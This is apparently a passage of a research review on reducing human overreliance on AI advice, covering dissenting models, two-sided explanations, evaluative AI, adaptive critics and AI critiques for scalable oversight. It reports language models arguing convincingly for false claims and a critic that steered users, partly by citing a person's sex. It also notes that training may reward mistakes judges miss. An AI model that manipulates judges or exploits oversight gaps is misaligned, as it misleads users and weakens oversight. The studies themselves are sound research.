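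The figures in *Does More Advice Help?* can be used to calculate how often the AI was right when a human second opinion disagreed with it. Workers who usually agreed with the AI disputed 40% of its wrong answers and about 18% of its right ones. Over the 20 reviews, that is 2 disputes of a wrong answer and 2.7 of a right one, so the AI was right in about 57% of the disputes. Workers who rarely agreed with the AI disputed 73% of its wrong answers and 69% of its right ones, so it was right in about 74% of those disputes, nearly the same as its overall accuracy of 75%. Their disagreement gave almost no information about whether the AI was wrong, yet it lowered reliance the most.

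A second model also gives no warning when it makes the same mistake as the first. In one of Reingold and colleagues' tests of training methods, a neural network corrected about 15 of the first model's 38 errors on 320 test reviews. On the rest, a user would have seen both models give the same wrong answer. The main experiment included no such cases. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that such agreement could make people more likely to accept an error, but Lu and colleagues found no increase in reliance when the second opinion agreed with the AI.

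### Training a model to disagree

Since separately trained models disagree on only a small share of inputs, *Dissenting Explanations* also describes ways to produce more disagreement. One method adds a penalty during training whenever the new model's prediction matches the first model's. Another gives extra weight to the training examples that the first model got wrong. A setting called λ controls the strength of either method.

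The table shows the hotel review results for each method at its strongest setting and for ordinary training. The counts follow from the researchers' reported percentages, which are averages over five training runs. Each method has its own ordinary-training baseline because the two methods used different batch sizes (the number of examples processed at a time).

| How the second model learned | Its accuracy | Reviews it disputed, of 320 | Disputes in which it was right |
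|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, small batches | 88.9% | 28 | 15 (55%) |
| Penalty for matching the first model | 80.7% | 53 | 14 (26%) |
| Ordinary training, large batches | 85.9% | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Extra weight on the first model's errors | 82.6% | 48 | 15 (32%) |

The penalty nearly doubled the number of disputes without correcting any more errors; on balance, all the additional disputes were over right answers. Extra weight did somewhat better, correcting about four more errors with 20 more disputes. The first model was more likely wrong than right when the network from ordinary training with small batches disagreed with it, but was right about three times in four when the network trained with the penalty disagreed.

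The researchers also produce a dissenting model for almost any given review. They add that review to the training data with the opposite label and train a new model. With 1,280 other reviews in the training data, the new model's prediction for the review flipped in 54% of cases. With only 320, which gave the added review more weight, it flipped in 91%, and the new model was still right on 84% of the test set. They can also train a finished neural network further on the single review until its prediction changes. That took 20 steps or fewer for nearly four fifths of the reviews and left overall accuracy at about 88%.

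A model made this way can look as reliable as the first one, but its overall accuracy doesn't show whether the prediction the user sees is right, because the researchers changed the model at exactly that point. If a method can produce an objection to every answer, the objections are right only as often as the first model is wrong, which here is 38 times in 320, or 12%. An objection can then help the user only through its content, if she notices that the highlighted words make a better case than the first model's.

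The second model's explanation may also differ little in content. When the network's prediction changed in fewer than five steps, the most influential words for the old and new versions overlapped by about 95%. A dissenting explanation from such a model would use almost the same words as the one-model display, with which people overrelied more. It is an open question whether the label "another model" would still reduce overreliance. If it did, the reduction would come from users' beliefs about the source, since the second model would have added almost no evidence.

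### Several models with explanations

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of one, three or five models, each with a short written explanation. The 260 participants in this part of the study judged 50 cases, predicting a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone wanted a second date. Every model was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and the study did not force the models to disagree. Participants answered once before and once after seeing the advice.

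When one of three models dissented, people kept their own correct answers against a wrong majority much more often, but they also switched to a correct majority much less often.

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / one dissenter | Switched to a right majority: unanimous / one dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
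| Dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

As with the film reviews, disagreement between models made people less willing to follow advice, whether it was good or bad. Models tend to disagree on harder cases, so the difficulty of the cases may explain part of the difference. When five models split three to two, participants' final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

In two of the tasks, participants did make better decisions with three models than with one. On the income task, for example, their accuracy was 73.7% with three models and 70.6% with one. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this partly to disagreement among the models, which they think encouraged people to reconsider. A simpler explanation is that the majority of three different models is often more accurate than any one of them, so participants had better advice to follow. The experiment can't separate these explanations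 because no group saw only the majority's prediction.

### Criticising the explanation itself

All of these second models and second opinions contradict the answer. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) proposes criticizing the explanation instead. Developers increasingly use language models to turn technical explanations, such as lists of influential features, into readable prose. Suh and colleagues worry that this prose makes a prediction sound more plausible without making it easier to judge. They cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which 306 people assessed loan applications and a conversational assistant's fluent answers led users to trust wrong predictions.

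Their alternative is to instruct the language model to act as a "helpful XAI adversary" (XAI means explainable AI). It could point out that two explanation methods disagree about which feature mattered most, or that lowering one feature by 10% would reverse the prediction. It could also warn that a method assumes the features are independent when they are not. These objections could be useful even when the answer is right, because users would learn how much they can conclude from the explanation.

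Suh and colleagues' position paper offers a table of suggested prompts but no user study, and they say the prompts still need testing. The hotel and film reviews give some reason for caution. Explanation methods often conflict, so a language model given these prompts could find something to criticise in nearly every case. Its objections would then be as uninformative as those of a model trained to flip every label. One of the prompts also asks users who disagree with the AI whether they have missed factors that influenced the model. If they were right to disagree, the question could persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

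## Showing arguments for and against from one system

Developers can also prompt a single language model twice, once to argue that an answer is right and once to argue that it is wrong, and show users both arguments.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) generated two-sided explanations for fact-checking. They gave GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, a claim and ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. For an ordinary explanation, they asked the model whether the claim was true and why. For a two-sided explanation, they used two prompts, one asking why the claim was true and the other asking why it was false.

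The ordinary prompt makes the model choose, so its explanation comes with an answer. The other two prompts each tell the model which conclusion to argue for, so the two texts together don't give the user a recommendation. A user can simply accept the answer in a one-sided explanation, but with a two-sided one she has to choose between two cases, even if she does it badly, for example by picking the longer text. She is therefore less likely to accept an answer without thinking, whether it is right or wrong.

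### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, makes a general case for decision-support software that doesn't recommend an answer. He imagines two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always recommends a choice and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never recommends a choice. Miller thinks most decision-support software resembles Bluster and should resemble Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

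His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones. If the clinician selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The clinician decides which diagnosis to examine next and when to stop. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes working software of this type, which generates evidence for and against skin cancer diagnoses from images.

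When a task has only two possible answers, evaluative AI and a two-sided explanation are nearly the same, because evidence against "true" is evidence for "false". With more options, evaluative AI gives the user more information, because an argument against one option may not favour any particular alternative.

Miller's main worry about recommendations is that people fixate on them and stop considering alternatives. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who did best settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. The study supports giving people contrary evidence more than it supports laying out every option at once, which may encourage the open-minded approach that did little good.

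Miller also expects resistance. Only three of more than 100 people surveyed during a talk preferred Bluster, but he predicts that people using such tools will choose less work and get worse results. He therefore recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are fairly important and infrequent, where people have time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, raises the same concern about effort.

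### Fact-checking with two sides

Si and colleagues tested two-sided explanations on claims that were deliberately hard to check. Online workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool other people, and half were false. The researchers divided 80 participants into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims.

The table separates claims by whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation gave the right answer. The last column is calculated from the reported means, weighted to reflect that ChatGPT was right on 78% of claims.

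| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 58.4% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 75.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 69.3% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73.5% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 77.3% |

When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people did worse with it than with no help. Showing both sides raised accuracy in these cases from 35% to 56%. When the one-sided explanation was right, showing both sides lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. Both differences were statistically significant.

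An accuracy of 56% on a true-or-false question is close to guessing, so showing both sides mostly kept ChatGPT from misleading people but did not lead many of them to the right answer. People shown Wikipedia passages did about as well (54%), and somewhat better on the claims that ChatGPT got right, though neither difference was significant. But the passages took longer to use, at about two and a half minutes per claim compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

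### The break-even point

Two sides gained 21 percentage points on claims that ChatGPT got wrong and lost 14 on claims it got right. By the break-even formula, they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 21 / (21 + 14) = 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so the change in accuracy would be

0.22 × 21 − 0.78 × 14 ≈ −6.3 percentage points

This is a calculation from the group averages, and Si and colleagues did not test it. It is also imprecise because each group had only 16 people. The reported variation between participants implies a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the true effect could be zero or a small gain, and the break-even point could be above 78%.

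Two-sided explanations made people somewhat better at telling ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones. With one-sided explanations, people gave the same answer as ChatGPT on 87% of the claims it got right and 65% of those it got wrong, a gap of 22 points. With two-sided explanations, which did not reveal ChatGPT's answer, they matched it on 73% and 44%, a gap of 29 points. But people also matched ChatGPT less often overall, and because it was usually right, this lowered their accuracy more than telling right answers from wrong ones better raised it.

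A system could limit this drawback by showing two sides only when its own answer is doubtful. Si and colleagues similarly suggest showing the explanation when it is probably right and the passages when it is probably wrong. But it is hard to find a group of cases on which the AI is right less than 60% of the time. Bansal and colleagues' AI was right 72% of the time even on the half of the reviews about which it was least confident.

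### Reporting illegal posts

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test. European Union law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. Facebook's form for Germany asks the user to choose from more than 20 legal provisions, which most people don't know well.

The researchers built a similar form, recruited 489 people in Germany, and kept 450 after exclusions. Each person looked through 12 invented social media posts, two of which were illegal, and chose a provision for each illegal post. One group of 150 had no AI assistance. Another saw one suggested provision with a short rationale. The third used evaluative AI, which offered arguments for and against several provisions and preselected none. In both AI groups, the assistance favored the right provision for one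 illegal post and a wrong one for the other. Evaluative AI did this by giving the favored provision stronger supporting arguments than the others.

When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people with evaluative AI chose the right provision, compared with 46.0% of those with a single suggestion. Overreliance was therefore at most 26% with evaluative AI and 54% with a single suggestion, because some people may have rejected the AI's provision and chosen another wrong one. When the AI was right, accuracy was 82.0% with evaluative AI and 86.7% with a single suggestion.

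The gain on wrong suggestions is clear, and larger than in the fact-checking study. The loss on right ones is much smaller than in that study and was not statistically significant. There may still have been a loss, since Sekwenz and colleagues tested whether the two accuracies were within five points of each other and could not establish that they were.

On the reported figures, evaluative AI would break even when the AI is right about 86% of the time (28 / (28 + 4.7)). It would raise accuracy by about 2.5 points if the AI were right 78% of the time, as ChatGPT was in the fact-checking study, and lower it by about 1.4 points if the AI were right 90% of the time. If the true loss were 13 points rather than 4.7, which is about the largest loss consistent with the data, the break-even point would fall to 68%.

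The benefit also depended on the kind of mistake the AI made. For a post that incites hatred, a near miss might be the provision on incitement to crime, an overbroad suggestion might be defamation of religion, and an irrelevant one might be data forgery. Near misses reduced accuracy the most, and evaluative AI helped much more with them than with irrelevant suggestions. People can probably see without help that a hateful post is not data forgery, but to reject a near miss they need to know what else the post might be.

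Some features of the experiment probably kept the loss small. The researchers classed two of the four types of illegal post as easy, including posts offering prescription drugs for sale, so many users could find the right provision without following the AI. Many of the less relevant provisions had only thin or placeholder arguments, so users had few plausible options to compare. A deployed system that argued fluently for every provision on the list would make the comparison harder.

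People also took longer with evaluative AI. When the AI was right, their median time per decision was 236 seconds, compared with 204 seconds with a single suggestion. Evaluative AI helped people choose better provisions, but it did not improve the reasons they wrote in their reports. Two trained raters scored those reasons for completeness and depth.

### Hiding the answer or adding the other side

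Both studies changed two things at once, since the groups that saw more sides also saw no recommendation. Hiding the recommendation might reduce overreliance by itself, because users have nothing to copy.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), also titled *From Evidence to Decision*, comes closest to separating the two changes. Participants judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw only evidence about all three price categories.

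The group that saw evidence about all three prices made more accurate decisions than either of the other groups. It overrelied less than the group that saw a recommendation, but underrelied slightly more. It also underrelied significantly less than the group that saw evidence about one price but no prediction. Neither of those two groups saw the AI's answer, so the difference between them shows that the extra evidence mattered.

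In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no such benefit. He asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. He scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the individual earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

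| Assistance | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 |

The differences between the groups were not significant, and four estimates per person make a noisy measure. Still, the version with buttons had the worst average, even though it most closely followed Miller's idea that users should control what they see. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened the evidence in every round.

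Hiding the recommendation didn't make people think through the cases themselves, either. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of each individual's characteristics on average, such as age or a university degree. Those who had to click buttons to see the evidence mentioned 1.6, about as few as people in the other AI groups. They may have relied on the AI to pick out what mattered, even though they still had to choose the answer.

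It is also unclear whether opposing arguments work better when they come from two systems instead of one. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes an experiment that could help answer this. Medical students and clinicians diagnose ten cases, the first five with a single recommendation and the rest with two competing diagnoses and arguments for each. One group receives both diagnoses from the same system, while the other receives each from a separate system that advocates for it. The researchers were still collecting data when they presented the design in 2025.

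### When the false side is convincing

Si and colleagues also asked participants to explain their judgments. With two-sided explanations, the most common reason (41.8%) was that one side was stronger. One participant thought the supporting text was "trying too hard" to make the claim true. In another 26.9% of cases, both texts supported the same answer, although ChatGPT had been prompted to argue opposite sides. For example, one false claim gave a price for the only verified original sled prop from the film *Citizen Kane*. The text meant to support it mentioned more than one sled, and a participant noticed that both texts therefore refuted the claim. Sometimes ChatGPT called a claim true when the prompt had asked why it was false.

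Weak arguments for the wrong side help users, and much of the method's success may have depended on them. A weak argument for a false claim suggests to readers that the model lacked good evidence. Contradictions also helped readers who saw only one side. When they correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself.

ChatGPT could also argue well for the wrong side. One false claim stated, among other things, that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins, with 2,326. The supporting text repeated that he ranks third, while the refuting text correctly put him fifth. Both texts cited Wikipedia and sounded equally sure, so participants could not tell from the style which rank was false, and some chose the wrong text.

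If a model argues equally well for true and false claims, readers can't tell which are true by comparing its arguments. This limits what two-sided explanations can achieve as models improve. In Ajwani and colleagues' study, GPT-4's defences of wrong answers raised readers' ratings much more than the older GPT-3.5-Turbo's did, though the measurements were noisy. A better model may also find better evidence for the true side, so its arguments for that side could remain stronger. But it will usually give more right answers too, so withholding its answers would deprive readers of correct ones more often.

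A system can instead show how strongly the evidence favours each side. Le and colleagues did this with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a feature x of the case, it is

log [ P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false) ]

If a given construction quality is three times as common among high-priced houses as among the rest, it has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. If it is a third as common, the weight is −1.1. This method shows when a hypothesis has little support, whereas a model prompted to argue each side can make a strong case for it.

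However, the weights can reveal the recommendation that the display was meant to hide. If the three prices start out equally likely, the model's prediction is the price with the highest total weight, so a user can add up the weights and copy the answer. When the model is wrong, the weights may also favour the wrong answer.

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, go further and propose ranking the options. Each piece of evidence and each hypothesis has a starting weight, and links show which ones support or attack others. The system uses these links to calculate a final strength for each option. In a simplified medical example, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator (a drug that opens the airways) at 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add evidence, and the system updates the ranking.

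Yin and colleagues present the ranking as the system's preference rather than a decision, but users may still treat the top option as a recommendation. Miller himself warned in 2023 that showing the probability of each option could cause the same fixation as recommending one. No user study has tested the proposal. Yin and colleagues hope that letting users challenge evidence will limit the harm when a language model invents some, but users must first suspect that the evidence is invented.

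Two-sided explanations can help with this by showing readers what to check. A reader has no particular reason to check the text that ranks Torre third until they see the other text, which ranks Torre fifth. One fact from a reliable source could then settle the question. Si and colleagues' participants couldn't easily do this, because the group with two-sided explanations saw no Wikipedia passages and the instructions discouraged searching the web. The researchers combined passages only with one-sided explanations, so they did not test whether two-sided explanations would make the passages quicker to use.

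## Challenging users according to their answer or their trust

A two-sided display gives every user the same arguments. A critic can instead wait until the user has committed to an answer, or has shown how much she trusts the AI, before deciding whether to object. The user then keeps or revises her answer.

When the user and the AI disagree, an objection to one answer favours the other, but when they agree, any objection counts against both. An adaptive critic therefore needs some evidence of who is likely to be wrong. Researchers have tried using the user's reasons, the user's stated trust, and a statistical estimate of what the user would have decided alone.

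### Objecting to every first answer

The simplest design uses no clue at all and objects to whatever the user says. In *Beyond Recommender*, 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They answered each item, saw some help from an AI model and answered again. The help took one of three forms:

- The recommender showed the model's prediction, with highlighted words for and against it.
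- The analyser, a form of evaluative AI, highlighted words for and against every category and marked two categories as likely.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the person's own answer, and named another category to consider. It did this even when the model agreed with the person.

Some participants worked with a model that was right on 90% of the items and others with one that was right on 65%, and the researchers told them which they had. People in a pilot answered correctly about 80% of the time, so roughly 16 of the devil's advocate's 20 objections would have been to correct answers.

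With the better model, people were most accurate when they used the recommender. With the weaker model, they were most accurate with the analyser, though its lead was significant only over the devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced overreliance compared with the recommender when the model was weaker. With the better model, it significantly reduced overreliance only compared with the analyser, and this result is uncertain because the model made just two mistakes in 20 items. The devil's advocate also increased underreliance with the weaker model, and it led to more underreliance than the recommender with the better model.

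An unconditional devil's advocate does have the advantage of objecting when the user and the AI make the same mistake, which a recommendation would confirm. With the weaker model, people in this situation did better with the devil's advocate than with the recommender, although there were too few cases for a statistical test. But the devil's advocate also objects when both are right, which is far more common. If people are right 80% of the time and the model 90%, both are right on at least 70% of the items.

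### Criticising the user's reasons

A critic could be more selective if it had the user's reasons for her answer. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) introduces a system that collects these reasons and tests them against a prediction model. Participants judged whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price, and ticked the features that supported their answer, such as living area or kitchen quality.

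The system then checks what happens to the model's confidence in the user's answer when it adds or removes one feature. If y is her answer, x the set of features she ticked and f a feature she left out, the change is

P(y | x and f) − P(y | x)

The system treats a missing feature as a gap in the user's reasoning if adding it would change the model's confidence by more than four percentage points in either direction. Suppose she predicts a high price because of the living area, and adding the age of the house would lower the model's confidence by 15 points. The system first asks how much the age would change her own confidence. It then shows her the model's figure and how often similar houses in the data sold for a high price. It runs a similar check for features she would do better to drop, and finally presents the strongest case for another price. It never shows her the model's own prediction.

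Of the 402 participants, 104 used this system, 97 received a recommendation with an explanation, 97 used an analyser and 104 had no AI. Everyone with AI help used it for ten houses, and the model was right on eight of them.

| | Recommendation with explanation | Criticism of the user's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |
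| Switched to the model's prediction after first disagreeing | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Mental demand (out of 5) | 3.33 | 3.89 |

All four differences are significant. Criticism cut overreliance by 12.7 points and raised underreliance by 7.9, so the two effects would cancel out with a model that is right about 62% of the time. The model in this study was right 80% of the time, so accuracy would fall by about 3.8 points even if every extra rejection of a wrong prediction led to the right price. Tian and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the criticism group and any other, including the group without AI. Criticism also did not make people significantly better at judging houses once the AI was gone.

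"Overreliance" is a slightly odd word for these results, since people who received criticism never saw the model's prediction. Hiding the prediction may explain part of the reduction. It can't explain all of it, because the analyser hid the prediction too, and its users moved to the model's answer 39.3% of the time. Another possible reason is that the critic often supported the user. It began with the points on which she and the model agreed, and it could point out features that strengthened her case. That would give her more reason to keep her first answer, right or wrong.

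Overreliance fell significantly only among people who knew something about property markets, people very familiar with AI, and people with a degree. These comparisons are exploratory, but they make sense because people can't use a criticism about one feature's effect on a probability unless they understand it.

### Objecting when trust is high

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use people's trust in the AI to decide when to challenge them. Participants answered 30 problems, each first alone and then again after seeing an AI's prediction and confidence. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Each experimental condition had either 30 laypeople, who answered science questions with two options, or 20 doctors, who chose between diagnoses. The AI was simulated, and was right 71% of the time in one version and 64% in another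 that overstated its confidence.

The researchers counted only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so their rates aren't comparable with those in *Beyond Recommender*. In these cases, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at higher trust.

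The system therefore chose explanations to counter whichever mistake was more likely. It added a few sentences supporting its prediction when trust was 4 or lower, and one or two reasons why the prediction might be wrong when trust was above 8. In the high-trust cases, these counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10 to 23% and raised accuracy by 8 to 20%, depending on the task and the version of the AI. In the low-trust cases, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13 to 31%.

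Counter-explanations reduced the combined rate of overreliance and underreliance by 19 to 36%. Overreliance fell by at most 23%, so underreliance must also have fallen in at least one setting. Criticism does not usually reduce underreliance, and the wording of the counter-explanations may explain why it did here. A typical one first gave the reason for a diagnosis such as bronchitis, then mentioned other possible diagnoses. This hedged argument for the answer is milder than an attack on it.

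Showing counter-explanations all the time worked less well. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse than they would have without any counter-explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading criticism closely when it always appears.

They also tried the method with a real language model, Meta's small LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each of two groups.

| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
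|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The model answered each question ten times, and its recommendation was the most common answer. For a counter-explanation, the system used the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts gave the same answer, the user saw no counter-explanation. Whether the user saw one therefore depended partly on whether the model's answers varied, as well as on the user's trust, and the experiment can't show how much each factor contributed to the results.

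The first of two reasons for caution about all of these gains is that the moments at which people report high trust may not be comparable between groups, even though the people were randomly assigned. Criticism may lower trust, so the high-trust moments that remain in the criticised group may come from different people and questions. Across all disagreements, whatever the level of trust, counter-explanations still helped in almost every setting, but less.

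The second is that the AI was hardly more accurate than its users, so criticism that lowers reliance on it risks little accuracy. Laypeople alone were right on 67% of the science questions. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, an AI that is right 71% of the time would be right in about 55% of their disagreements. A critic would then improve accuracy if it cut overreliance by more than about 1.2 times the amount it raised underreliance. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the cut would have to be more than four times the increase. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that a user who trusts such an AI highly may be correct about it.

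### Estimating trust without asking

Outside an experiment, few people would rate their trust after every answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from the history of each session. They tested five methods, including the AI's accuracy on the last five questions, a running average of its successes and a regression model. The best had a correlation of 0.51 with people's own ratings. None had an F1 score above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for detecting either low or high trust. A detector would score 0.5 if it caught half of the high-trust moments and half of its alarms were false.

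Those methods also received feedback after each question on whether the AI had been right, which a deployed system would usually lack. Without that feedback, an assistant that adapts to trust would probably challenge many of the wrong people.

### Choosing the argument that will move the user

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to predict the user's decision rather than their trust. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend. They received recommendations from a model that was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short comment on each feature of a case, such as how ten years of education might affect a person's income.

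In a first experiment with 284 people, neither showing all of these comments at once nor showing them one by one in random order significantly changed accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

The researchers then used the data to train a model of how people react to the comments. For each new case, the system predicts what the user would decide alone and combines this with the AI's recommendation to get a "target" decision, which tends to be more accurate than either. It then looks for the comment r that will do most to move the user towards the target, scoring each one by

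log [ P(user chooses target after seeing r) / P(user chooses target before) ]

The system also takes into account which comments it could show later. After each comment, the user clicks to agree or disagree, and the system updates its estimate of what she will decide. It stops when no remaining comment is likely to help.

The second experiment had 844 participants across the two tasks. On both, this method reduced overreliance compared with the AI alone and with every other way of showing the comments. Underreliance did not rise, and in most comparisons it did not change significantly. On the income task, accuracy was higher than with the AI alone, and on the reoffending task it was higher than with any other way of showing the comments.

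This is the best result of any adaptive critic here, probably because the critic's objections were well timed. On the income task, 51% of the comments people saw supported the AI's recommendation when it was right, but only 21% did when it was wrong. That difference owes little to GPT-4's own judgement, since GPT-4 was right only 59% of the time on income and 56% on reoffending when it made the predictions itself. The information about when to doubt the AI came from combining the AI's recommendation with a prediction of human judgement, and GPT-4 wrote the comments.

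Li and colleagues warn that the same method makes it fairly easy to steer people towards a worse target, such as harsher predictions for one group of defendants. Even with a good target, the system picks comments because they change people's minds. To persuade people that someone had a high income, one of the comments it used most often was that the person was male.

### Content or delay

A critic also makes people spend longer on a decision, and the extra time might explain the benefit. Designers can add time or effort without criticism, for example by asking for the user's answer before showing the AI's, or by giving only part of an explanation. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that these functions can reduce overreliance, though they sometimes increase underreliance.

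*Beyond Recommender*, Tian and colleagues, and Srinivasan and Thomason all asked every participant for a first answer, including those who got plain recommendations. Their comparisons therefore show what criticism adds when people have already thought for themselves. It may add more or less when people see the AI's answer straight away.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a pause directly, on the science questions. When trust was high, the system showed its prediction, asked the user to consider it carefully and blocked her final answer for ten seconds. This reduced the combined error rate and improved accuracy, so people can catch some mistakes without being shown an argument. The timing or wording seems to matter, because a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking", shown before the prediction when trust was low, had little effect. No experiment compared the pause with a counter-explanation.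 The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, which may account for part of their benefit.

Li and colleagues give the clearest evidence that content matters. In a follow-up experiment, with 50 people per group on each task, everyone saw about the same number of comments, but people who saw chosen comments were still more accurate and overrelied less than those who saw random ones. In the main experiment, the group with chosen comments saw fewer of them, about three per income case compared with nearly five for the group that saw comments in random order, so the benefit evidently didn't come from spending more time on the comments.

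Han and Martelaro (2026) found similar evidence in a study of design work, *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, each student spent about 15 minutes reviewing their own work, following written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, or facing an AI agent that raised objections on behalf of those people. All then revised their proposals.

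Students who only reviewed their work edited 0.53 ideas on average, compared with 1.60 for those with written instructions and 1.93 for those with the agent. All three groups had the same amount of time, so extra time can't explain the difference. The agent did not lead to significantly more edits than the instructions, so most of the effect may come from telling people what to look for. But the agent's objections were more specific than the instructions. For example, after the agent objected that older residents might not use smartphones, one student changed a chatbot that answered every question into one that passed people on to a call centre. Design proposals have no right answer, so the study can't show whether the edits were improvements.

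The pause and the chosen comments probably help with different mistakes. A pause can help a user who knows enough to see the problem but hasn't looked for it, while a comment can supply a fact or argument that the user lacks.

### Effort and annoyance

People generally don't enjoy this kind of help. Tian and colleagues got usable opinions from 102 people whose reasons had been criticized. Of these, 75 said they would rather have a plain recommendation, though they hadn't used a system that gave one, and 22 preferred the criticism. Those who disliked the criticism mostly said that it gave them too much information or made them doubt themselves. In *Beyond Recommender*, people were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate whether the model was good or bad.

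The design students were more positive. They rated their enjoyment of the agent at 5.13 out of 7, although Han and Martelaro had deliberately given it an adversarial tone. One student reported ignoring the aggressive tone and focusing on the information. Another felt discouraged because the agent seemed to criticise every part of the design. The students could label objections as useful or not, and they marked about a quarter as not useful. Criticism may be easier to take when users can dismiss it and when there is no correct answer they could have missed.

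Giving users control has its own drawback, because they can block challenges they need. The students could tell the agent not to challenge an idea by placing it in a designated frame, and 11 of the 15 did so. Some protected plans to build the site around AI or a chatbot, saying the benefits would outweigh the risks. Users of a decision aid would probably also protect the answers they feel surest about, including some that are wrong.

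A critic that challenges users less often would require less effort, and Li and colleagues show that it can also be more effective. However, their system needed data from earlier users on the same task and a second source of judgement good enough to show when the AI was likely to be wrong.

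## AI critiques and debates presented to human judges

A critic's bad objection can persuade a user to abandon a right answer, especially if nobody replies to it. Researchers have tested two ways of presenting criticism of AI output to human judges. In a critique, a person or an AI system points out flaws in the output, and the judge decides which flaws are real. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers over several turns, and each can attack the other's arguments. A static two-sided explanation also presents both cases, but neither text responds to the other.

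Most of this research is about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their output, so training may reward mistakes that judges miss. The experiments mainly measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict and rarely report overreliance or underreliance.

### Critiques of summaries and code

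In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write summaries and to criticise them. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, although the narrator is plainly playing the video game Minecraft. The critique is that the summary should mention the game, which anyone who has the story can quickly confirm.

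In the main experiment, paid reviewers listed as many flaws as they could find in each summary. For half of the summaries, they also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy or edit. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. Reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time without the model's critiques and 45% of the time with them.

The writers of these misleading summaries then checked the reviewers' criticisms. They considered 73% valid when reviewers had worked alone and 71% when reviewers had seen the model's critiques. The proportion of invalid criticisms barely changed, but reviewers with the model's help wrote more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, based on the reported averages.

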